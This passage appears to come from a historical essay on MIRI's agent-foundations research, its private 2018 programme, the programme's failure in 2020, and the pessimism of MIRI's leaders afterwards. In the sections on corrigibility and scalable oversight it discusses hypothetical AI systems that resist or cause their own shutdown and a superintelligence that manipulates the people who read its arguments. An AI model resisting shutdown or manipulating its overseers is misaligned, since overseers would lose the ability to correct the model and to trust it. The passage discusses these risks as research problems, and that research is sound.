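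The other two papers dealt with separate halves of logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. A reviewer objected that the method's running time grows doubly exponentially and that a user probably cannot tell how far the current probability is from its final value. One of the advisers added that a guarantee about a system's eventual beliefs gives little assurance about a system that must act after limited computation. This adviser preferred research such as a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates future rewards.

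The remaining paper was about how to learn from patterns in computations, such as those that produce the digits of π, when their results arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof but thought they could be repaired. Another wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

### MIRI's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with nearly all of the "day or two" review. He found neither logical uncertainty paper especially compelling alone. He found it more interesting that the simple method for respecting logic did not work with the simple method for learning patterns. Attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. He also saw a doubly exponential running time as progress, because earlier models of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all. Jessica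 Taylor, one of the paper's authors, published clarifications to fill the gaps in the proof.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction. The later result supports MIRI on this point, though a reviewer who saw only the two papers could hardly have known that they would fit together.

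Soares had also recorded predictions before the review. He gave the paper on delays an 8 percent chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer, and "Inductive Coherence" 20 percent. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10 percent, which proved too pessimistic, and he wrongly expected that nobody would find serious faults in the proofs. He thought a paper on reflective oracles would do better than any of the four and gave it more than 40 percent, but Open Philanthropy did not include it. The poor reception mostly matched what MIRI expected, so it can't count as a surprise that shook the researchers' confidence.

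The predictions also make the reviews harder to interpret, because MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. In a note that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that progress at this stage mainly meant clearer concepts. He counted Armstrong's utility indifference as progress even though it had failed, because anyone who knew about it would understand that building a safe off switch was an unsolved problem. He expected the techniques that eventually mattered to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think they could have found them too. He thought complicated proofs were a sign that researchers were still confused.

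This plausibly describes some good theoretical work, including Turing's, but it gives outsiders no obvious way to tell a simple insight from a trivial one. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as the institute built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

Logical induction soon provided part of such a record. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed and increased its support earlier than planned. It now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", but it remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions.

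### Dewey's assessment of "highly reliable agent design"

Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He examined "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for everything in the agenda except corrigibility and value specification. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of why the work was necessary. After more than 100 hours of attempts by Open Philanthropy to write a detailed case, he settled on a simple one:

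1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to begin with such an account.

Dewey accepted the premise about impact, at least for certain systems. He also agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of good reasoning, and that an AI would be very worrying if nobody could describe what it was doing clearly enough to be confident in it.

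But he doubted that agent foundations would supply the description. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or correct an AI system. AIXI came close to what MIRI wanted, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Engineers would have to approximate any such theory, and might lose its attractive properties in doing so. In favor of the research, he noted that basic research by people who found existing explanations unsatisfying had an outstanding record, and cited Maxwell and Turing among his examples. He added that two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him AIXI inspired their work, and that advanced AI might not resemble the systems of 2017.

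Soares answered in the comments that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He considered Bayesian probability a better precedent, since it helps researchers justify and understand methods that only approximate it. This is a fair reply to the claim that no precedent exists. But probability theory was already old when machine learning adopted it, so the example doesn't show that researchers can develop such a theory in time for a particular technology.

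On minor mistakes, Dewey agreed only that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Soares also restated the premise more cautiously. He argued that decisions that look small early in the design can make a system extremely difficult to align later, though he did not think the code had to be free of bugs. He compared such decisions to the choice in the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop an AI from working or make it visibly misaligned in a way its developers could not correct in time.

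The conclusion also depends on there being no better approach. Dewey preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system would not need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a vague one would be enough to show that people do not want it to kill them and that it should ask when unsure. Dewey expected early failures to reveal any serious need for theory, though he admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. He also accepted that some of MIRI's topics, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for his preferred approach. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because far fewer people had scrutinised it.

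Dewey also gave weight to the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers. He doubted that MIRI's position outside academia and unfamiliar writing style fully explained it, because researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility. Lack of enthusiasm is uncertain evidence, though. Dewey himself thought MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward, and he attributed its small following among philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication.

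He put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent if they did little other alignment research, and at about 10 percent after allowing for other research. He thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view a probability as low as 1 percent, and he wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing size.

### Failed results or doubtful relevance

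The reviewers' doubts about the pace of the work were largely independent of their doubts about its relevance. One adviser considered Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected AI systems to reason by heuristics and use proofs only occasionally. They thought that if systems based on proofs did arrive, they would probably take much longer, and there would be easier ways around the Löbian obstacle.

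Reviewers complained about small contributions, impractical algorithms and one proof with repairable gaps, but none reported that the methods had failed at something they were supposed to achieve. Soares thought the main disagreement was about two other questions. He thought aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder than the advisers expected, and he was more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. More theorems about logical uncertainty would not have settled either question, so the advisers could have remained sceptical even if MIRI had worked much faster.

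### What slow progress implies about difficulty

In 2021 John Wentworth published a research plan that began with resolving basic confusions about agency, and he gave it better than even odds of working in time. If MIRI had spent years on the same task without success, that would be a reason to doubt his estimate.

Wentworth replied that MIRI had mostly been asking different questions. He wanted a theory that covered bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks. He argued that someone looking for such a theory would treat tiling as a simple model of evolution, starting with agents that copy themselves, adding small mutations, and comparing the results with real organisms. MIRI had instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors, which made sense for a particular kind of AI with guaranteed properties. Wentworth therefore thought slow progress at MIRI was weak evidence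 that a general theory was hard to find.

Scott Garrabrant disagreed about MIRI's aims. He divided its work into periods led by Yudkowsky (2001–2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014–2016) and himself (from 2017). Almost all the people had changed between periods, but he believed that the subject had always been agency in general. He argued that a group interested in one specific type of AI would have rejected proof-based agents as too different from that type.

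Wentworth and Garrabrant nearly agreed on how important self-reference was. Wentworth expected it to become much easier to analyse once researchers understood simpler agents, but he conceded that his work would have looked more like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the main bottleneck. Garrabrant proposed that Wentworth lower his confidence at least as much as he would if MIRI had been doing Wentworth's work for half as long. Garrabrant added that this was not a large adjustment, because over the previous decade MIRI had averaged only about four agent-foundations researchers whose work was public enough to judge, and Wentworth accepted this.

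Four people working for ten years make about 40 researcher-years, or 20 after Garrabrant's discount. How much this should matter depends on how soon one expected a breakthrough. Suppose that a tractable field produces breakthroughs at random, at a steady average rate of one every *E* researcher-years, and that an intractable field never produces any. The chance that a tractable field produces none in *n* researcher-years is then e^(−*n*/*E*). Someone who starts with a 50 percent belief in tractability should revise it as follows.

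| Effort expected per breakthrough | Belief after 20 researcher-years without one | Belief after 40 researcher-years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 researcher-years | 38% | 27% |
| 200 researcher-years | 48% | 45% |

A decade of MIRI's work should make someone who expected quick success noticeably more doubtful, but it hardly changes anything for someone who expected a long search. Wentworth was closer to expecting quick success, because he predicted a workable paradigm within about five years. If four people were enough to produce it, the expected effort would be 20 researcher-years, and even Garrabrant's discounted figure would lower a 50 percent belief to 27 percent. Wentworth could answer that his more direct approach would be faster, but then his confidence has to come from that approach and not from MIRI's small size.

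The calculation also assumes that no breakthrough occurred. That is reasonable if a breakthrough means a general theory of agents, but someone who counts logical induction as a breakthrough would draw the opposite conclusion. In either case, the calculation concerns only whether the problems can be solved, and doesn't address Dewey's question of whether a solution would help.

### Later verdicts on the quality of the work

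Opinions remained just as divided after prosaic alignment became dominant. In 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking personally, said the agent-foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and had produced ideas that became basic to discussions of agency. The employee was answering a question about which MIRI projects had succeeded, in a discussion of whether to donate to the institute, so the judgement is not impartial. The claim is also about influencing how people talk, which is easier than producing a theory that engineers can use.

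A very early entrant to the field, whom the paper on cooperation by proof credits with its main result, gave a less flattering opinion. In 2026 they wrote that agent foundations had little connection to the alignment of the AI systems companies were then developing. They called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and said they had "a bit of allergy to overselling". They still loved the work and had no obvious reason to disparage it, but they doubted its usefulness.

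They were replying to Ngo, who had defended both the results and the approach. Ngo reported that a logic professor considered the 2013 paper on probabilistic truth groundbreaking and thought it belonged in every logic textbook. He found very deep insights in the work on decision theory and cooperation by proof, though he admitted that nobody had yet built on them in a way that made their depth obvious. Another critic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that motion and life must also have looked too complicated before Newton and Darwin, and that a subject can seem messy because nobody understands it yet. His reply shows that apparent messiness is poor evidence against a theory, but it gives no reason to think this programme is close to a theory, and some subjects have stayed messy.

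### Disagreement about use, or lost confidence

Most critics of agent foundations had never relied on its methods. The professors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 belonged to other research communities, and the advisers mostly expected AI to develop in a direction where the methods would not apply. Their scepticism therefore can't be the loss of confidence that Kuhn described.

Opinion among those who followed the work closely did not decline steadily either. Open Philanthropy became somewhat more favourable between 2016 and 2017. Wentworth criticised MIRI's choice of questions in 2021 while calling it the best organisation for this kind of research, and he and Garrabrant endorsed each other's programmes. In 2026 the early contributor objected that the theory describes agents unlike the ones people are building, which closely resembles what the advisers had said ten years earlier. Dai's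 doubts about updateless decision theory are the clearest exception.

The published opinions fit a long-standing disagreement about whether the research was useful much better than they fit a collapse of trust in its methods. But they leave out any researcher who lost faith and took another job without explaining why in public.

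## MIRI's move to private research in 2018 and the programme it gave up in 2020

From 2017 onwards, outsiders could judge only part of MIRI's research, because the institute moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy programme and kept the technical details private. In December 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed, and some readers took this to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations.

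### Why MIRI started a new programme

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff expected AGI sooner than they had the previous August. They pointed to growing investment in AI, leading laboratories that openly aimed at AGI, and AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's researchers did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035.

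MIRI responded by giving more weight to scenarios in which AGI resembles existing machine-learning systems. It also planned to spend 2017 on some "very preliminary and exploratory" safety research, which it would keep private until at least late that year, and it began looking for software engineers.

The same document compared MIRI's forecasts for its public research with its later assessments, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

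| Topic | 2015: forecast, result | 2016: forecast, result | 2017: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

These figures are a rare record of what MIRI's researchers expected before they knew the results. Results in error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, fell short of their forecasts two years in a row. Results in logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, the most mathematical parts of the agenda, met or exceeded every forecast. MIRI graded its own work, and each score reflects only the largest result in a category. Still, an institute that had lost faith in its methods would be unlikely to record its two best years just before changing direction. Soares lowered the forecasts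 for 2017 partly because MIRI would spend fewer hours on some topics and partly because he expected progress on them to be harder.

### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI described the new programme in general terms in November 2018. The programme grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier.

The most ambitious idea was to replace gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer repeatedly measures a network's errors and slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce those errors. The trained network may perform very well even though nobody chose the numbers or knows in detail what they do. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent that produced systems people could understand and align. It did not expect to match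 gradient descent in efficiency or ease of use, and wrote that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon".

A related aim was to work out parts of thinking that could be transparent. MIRI did not want to return to the hand-written symbolic rules that had given early AI a kind of transparency. It also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested in software.

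MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before it runs. Researchers can use such checks to state abstract ideas precisely and quickly find out whether they are consistent. This gave the work clearer feedback than most of agent foundations had. It also widened the pool of possible recruits, because MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician and now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up its research. It aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, and by the time of its review of 2018 it had added three, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett.

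Charlie Steiner questioned the central idea in a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post that linked to MIRI's announcement. Steiner argued that any program able to recognise cats will be very complicated, whatever method produces it, and thought designers might at best arrange the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. MIRI had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether it had an answer.

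The new programme was also in some tension with the reasons MIRI had given in 2017. Shorter timelines made it more likely that AGI would come from ordinary machine learning, and therefore less likely that a slower and unfamiliar alternative would be ready in time. MIRI accepted this risk because it thought people could not align a system built on existing principles.

### The case for keeping results private

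In the same announcement, MIRI made most of its research, including much of agent foundations, "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI moved to private research partly because it thought it would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares also believed that some confusions can be resolved only after others, so adding outside researchers would not necessarily shorten the work.

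Soares thought outsiders would lose little from MIRI's move to private research, because early results were of hardly any use to them. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was at Faraday's stage at best, and he had often met people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose.

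The best-known reason for MIRI's move to private research was fear of speeding up AI capabilities. MIRI used two comparisons to explain why it could not predict the effect of a discovery. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If one length is between 2 and 3 metres and another is between 4 and 5, the total is between 6 and 8. The method keeps errors under control but doesn't make calculations faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning, even though it cannot classify pictures by itself. MIRI did not know which of these its own insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

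This fear had also begun to affect how researchers thought. Some said they avoided whole areas of ideas because they had not yet worked out whether those ideas would be dangerous to share. MIRI tried retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, and participants reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could develop an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares added that people concentrate better when they aren't imagining how others will see their work, though he considered this a minor benefit.

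The claims that the same results were useless to others and too dangerous to publish are compatible if a result is useless when new but becomes powerful after years of development. But that kind of danger matters most if AGI is far away, when there is less reason to hurry. MIRI acknowledged this, and explained that its staff disagreed too much about timelines to adopt a policy that would be safe only if AGI came soon. The argument from freedom of thought does not depend on timelines, but it rested on researchers' accounts of their own experience, not on a comparison of their output.

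MIRI expected substantial costs, and it named five:

- It would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer insights and less criticism from them in return.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Secrecy itself would have social costs and take effort to maintain.

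MIRI planned to make up for some of the recruiting losses with workshops and other efforts. It was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. It expected to bear the other drawbacks in full, which it could do partly because money had become less scarce. Overall, it expected the policy to speed up its research significantly.

### Criticism from outside and inside

Several commenters on Bensinger's post accepted the reasoning but thought the losses were serious. Ben Pace called secrecy a very bad strategy for building a field of alignment research, though he thought it made sense for an institute concentrating entirely on its own progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make later breakthroughs were not yet researchers and were learning the subject from MIRI's published work. He suggested that MIRI at least post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.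 A doctoral student working on corrigibility expected to be frustrated if years of effort only repeated what MIRI already knew.

John Maxwell argued for having several independent alignment teams. He cited NASA, where three teams write separate versions of the same software and the final system goes by majority vote, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. Alignment teams working separately might likewise notice one another's errors. Secrecy prevents such teams from comparing results, which is where most of the benefit would come from.

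Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described the effects inside the institute in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that ran events with MIRI.) She recalled that many researchers were working on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. The institute told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

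Taylor also disagreed with the leadership about how soon AGI would arrive. She said that people discouraged her from publishing her estimate, arguing that open discussion would make AI come sooner. She found it hard even to criticise these restrictions, because that meant discussing things she was supposed to keep quiet about.

Taylor's former employer replied in a discussion under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and mentioned a long-standing difficulty in communicating with her. Others thought Taylor had gone too far in comparing MIRI with Leverage Research, another Californian organisation. One person who had looked into both believed the secrecy was much more severe at Leverage.

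Taylor wrote four years after leaving, and she left before the formal policy of 2018, so her account is evidence about how secrecy began, not how it worked later. If she was right about the rule against asking questions, it had a drawback that MIRI's list barely covered. Soares wanted to remove barriers within each researcher's own thinking, but a rule like this keeps researchers from learning about each other's work, so the executive in the middle has to recognise every useful connection.

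### The admission of December 2020

MIRI was optimistic about the new programme at first. In November 2018 it wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some staff hoped the research would eventually lead to ways to attack every basic problem in aligning an AI that performs limited tasks. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but considerably slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

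A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution at MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory.

Soares also argued that research that might eventually succeed was of little use if someone built AGI first, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning for one with a real chance. MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, so lack of money did not force the decision. Changes in working conditions may have hastened it. During the pandemic, many researchers had moved to quieter areas, where they lived and worked in small groups, and MIRI reported that they had been testing their assumptions and changing course more quickly.

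Some staff left because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme, and a third group explored new ideas. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

The programme MIRI gave up in 2020 is the clearest case in its documents of work falling short of a recorded expectation. In 2018 its researchers did not expect the work to fail soon, but within about two years its leaders had stopped relying on it. Whether this was an anomaly in Kuhn's sense depends on the cause, because only a flaw in the theory would count against the shared approach. Poor execution would reflect on the researchers instead. Soares left all three explanations open.

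After this admission, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said their next plans were unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere. They didn't adopt prosaic methods or any other rival approach.

### Which programme failed

One reader described the announcement as MIRI giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the institute was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017, not its agent foundations projects. The reader answered that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any research into the foundations of agency. Bensinger meant the original agenda and the problems of embedded agency that grew out of it.

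Much of the confusion comes from these two uses of the term. The programmes themselves differed in several ways.

| | Agent foundations | 2017 research directions |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Theorems and conceptual analysis | Software experiments guided by theory |
| Typical question | How can an agent trust its own later beliefs? | What could replace gradient descent? |
| Publication | Public at first, largely private from 2018 | Technical details always private |
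| State in December 2020 | Continuing | No longer the leaders' main effort |

MIRI's 2020 statement supports Bensinger. It says that other programmes, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, had run in parallel with the 2017 directions. Soares described the failed project as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. Logical induction and functional decision theory never had that aim.

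There is nevertheless a good case for the opposite reading, that the two programmes were so closely related that a failure in one could count against the other. In 2018 MIRI called its new work "quite contiguous" with its research in the style of agent foundations. It described both as deconfusion and as different angles on the same problem, and warned that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. Fallenstein and Soares worked on both, and Soares's unpublished tiling solution came to him during the new work, which suggests that one programme could help the other.

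How much the programme's failure counts against agent foundations depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. Poor execution of a software project would tell us little about whether the agenda's mathematics was sound. If the subject was too difficult, that would be discouraging for agent foundations too, but not decisive, because a practical replacement for gradient descent may be much harder to produce than a clearer concept. Only a flaw in ideas that both programmes used would damage agent foundations directly. Someone who gives "flawed theory" a one in three chance, and thinks such a flaw is equally likely to lie in the shared ideas or in those specific to the new programme, should put the chance that the failure exposed a flaw in agent foundations at about one in six.

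It was therefore the 2017 programme that failed, and its failure is a modest reason to doubt the older one. Bensinger's correction also leaves out a change in priorities. In another statement, made after *AGI Ruin* appeared in 2022, a MIRI employee said that the institute had gone "all-in" on the 2017 directions and had diversified away from the agent-foundations agenda years earlier, though individual researchers continued it. Agent foundations therefore stopped being MIRI's leading programme while its results were still meeting most expectations, and it did not become the leading programme again when its replacement failed.

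### Whether MIRI meant to build an AI itself

People still disagree about whether MIRI meant this research to supply concepts to whoever eventually built AGI or hoped to build a safe system itself. The first aim required understanding that others could use, while the second required a working design, and MIRI could have proved good theorems and still been far from one.

Wei Dai reopened the argument in late 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), which criticises what Dai calls MIRI's plan, from about 2013, to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's older word for aligned. Dai first described it as a plan to take over the world to reduce the risk of human extinction, but softened this after objections.

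Dai argues that people could have seen the plan was bad without knowing how hard alignment would be. In his view, a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden danger, so it would have been reckless to switch the system on, and there was no point in building it otherwise. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have entrusted to them. Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that a larger and more democratic project would face many of the same problems, and that Dai needed to compare the plan with a feasible alternative.

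The evidence that the plan existed in the early years is strong. In a video from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one. A MIRI article from around 2013 reported that he usually spoke of Friendly AI as something that MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", would create. The mission statement MIRI adopted in 2013 was more cautious, and mentioned implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence only "as necessary".

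MIRI's aims in the later years are less clear. Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a plan to make technical progress, build up a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He said he understood the confidential period much less well, but thought MIRI might then have been trying to build an aligned system. Taylor recalled discussions at MIRI of a "pivotal act". This meant a single action by an AI that would prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, such as melting all the world's graphics processors, which AI companies use for training. She did not claim to know that MIRI intended to carry out such an act itself, and Soares had told her that the small group in such plans need not be MIRI.

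The question came up again in 2026 in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's retrospective. It quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2017 that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". Ngo's *What just happened?* sums up the wider community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, which would not require the community to build anything.

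MIRI's 2018 announcement suggests that the institute meant to supply concepts to others. MIRI wrote of passing on its understanding "to those who will need it" before anyone built AGI, and said that its findings would eventually have to leave the institute to be useful. Yudkowsky's remark is compatible with this, because he could have expected another organisation to build the system while he or Soares guided it. The public evidence supports Dai's description of the early plan, but it does not establish that the 2017 programme was an attempt to build AGI. The programme had a more practical target than the 2014 agenda, which is another reason not to treat the programme's failure as a failure of the agenda.

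### What secrecy does to the evidence

Secrecy makes a crisis harder to detect. If MIRI had proved in 2019 that no transparent alternative to gradient descent could work, or had found a promising design, it might have kept the result private to avoid helping AI companies. Either way, outsiders would have seen only that it published little. Even the 2020 announcement gave no technical account of what the researchers had tried, so outsiders cannot use it to decide among Soares's three explanations.

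Public work on agent foundations became a poor guide to the private work. Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations research, had forecast scores of 3 for public progress in 2018 on both decision theory and embedded world-models, but later gave them 2 and 1. Robust delegation scored 1 against a forecast of 2, while subsystem alignment met its forecast of 2. MIRI explained that more of the year's research had remained private than Garrabrant had expected, and warned readers not to judge its overall progress by these scores, which an outsider could easily read as the beginning of a decline. The warning is reasonable, but outsiders could not check whether the private work was going any better.

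A crisis in Kuhn's sense happens to a community, so its members must know about the failures. If Taylor's account is accurate, even researchers in the same building could not always have compared their difficulties. A few senior people at MIRI could have lost confidence in a shared idea while everyone else continued to use it, and the public record would look much as it does now. Former staff's statements about their own beliefs are therefore better evidence of a crisis in that period than the number of papers MIRI published.

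MIRI's policy of keeping research private could also have weakened agent foundations without any intellectual failure. Students had less new work to learn from, and outside researchers had fewer results to build on. Prosaic researchers were publishing methods that a newcomer could try on an existing model, which gave people choosing a field in 2019 a practical reason to join them.

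## MIRI's pessimism of 2021–2022 and its turn to policy

In late 2021 MIRI's leaders began to explain in public why they had so little hope. In November they released a transcript of a September discussion in which Yudkowsky took questions from mostly anonymous guests. A series of written dialogues with other researchers followed. Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first, with Soares as moderator, and Christiano and several others joined later. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last exchange, appeared in March 2022 (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022).

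Around April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". A MIRI employee later said that the title and the post's last answer were jokes but the rest was sincere. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, and that survival was so unlikely that people should aim to improve humanity's odds without expecting to win. He measured "dignity" by the logarithm of those odds, so doubling them from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would count as much as doubling them from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10.

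In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism at length in *AGI Ruin*. He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a powerful AGI that performed one world-changing task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky was not speaking for everyone at MIRI. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. The pessimism that changed MIRI's strategy was mainly his and Soares's. Their reasons were problems with the theory, its slow progress, and the weakness of every alternative.

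### Whether the theory was wrong

*AGI Ruin* is pessimistic about corrigibility, one of the agenda's own problems. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. He now thought that corrigibility went against the nature of goal-directed reasoning. He compared training an AI to be corrigible to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that has learned arithmetic. The exception might survive in training, but would probably break on very different problems.

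In 2015 Soares and colleagues had called the shutdown problem wide open, so this was a real loss of hope, though less clearly a loss of confidence in the method. Researchers had first found the difficulty by using formal models, and in 2021 Yudkowsky still praised Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem for showing why corrigibility is hard.

Yudkowsky was more doubtful about what theorems could establish for neural networks. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that computers should run powerful AI software only after verifying a proof that it was safe. He noted that such proofs are easy to check, since one 500-line program can quickly verify a library of 38,000 theorems. Yudkowsky asked what theorem would be proved. An engineer can prove that rounding errors in a network's arithmetic stay within certain bounds, but that doesn't show whether the network is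 trying to harm people. Even if researchers could read an AI's goal, they would still have to show that it corresponded to what they intended in the world outside the computer.

Agent foundations has a version of this problem, because someone has to connect a theorem about an idealised agent to a real network. But MIRI had used proofs only as a simple setting for studying self-trust, and Yudkowsky's objection to Omohundro does not apply to that use.

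Yudkowsky did describe one failed expectation in the discussion. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity AI systems needed before they began to generalise, and how quickly they improved with more computing power. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that fast gains would come from methods such as AI self-improvement. Now he could imagine developers reaching or passing human level without such methods. This is about as close to an anomaly as these documents come, but the expectation was about how people would build AI, and its failure did not contradict anything in the theory of agents. The main effect was to make AGI seem nearer.

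Yudkowsky also kept the belief that had made agent foundations attractive. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence works. He denied that alignment has a similar core, but he expected simple solutions to exist. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the simple solutions in such a book to a change in the rule that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile rule, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked better. His faith in the imaginary textbook suggests that he still believed in the value of basic theory.

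### Whether the theory was too slow

Yudkowsky also complained that alignment research was moving too slowly. He asked his guests to imagine that AGI arrived after some number of years and that alignment research continued at its current pace until then. In that scenario, he expected everyone to die very quickly, and he doubted that more money would help.

In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky described two constraints. Researchers had a time limit, because he expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. They also had to succeed on their first attempt with a sufficiently dangerous system, because failure would leave nobody to try again. He considered either constraint terrifying on its own. He thought people would work out which ideas were right if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

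In 2022 a MIRI employee gave a similar account of the institute's own work. Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past research had failed, though they thought something had come of it. Results were arriving too slowly for them to consider any of MIRI's programmes essential to survival. Some researchers were still working on the older programmes, but the institute no longer focused on any of them. At the end of 2024 MIRI officially stated that its own research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

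### Whether anyone else would succeed

MIRI's slow progress was more alarming because its leaders did not trust any other approach. Yudkowsky said Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, though he admired Christiano for having any and wished the field had ten more people like him. He thought Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, was at least working towards something important but would get "far too little done far too late". Most other work seemed fake, pointless or predictable to Yudkowsky.

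His objection to scalable oversight, methods in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, was more specific. People may be able to check small steps of reasoning, but he had seen no plausible account of how those steps would add up to trustworthy results that no person could check. Merely reading the arguments of an untrustworthy superintelligence would be dangerous, because it could manipulate the reader.

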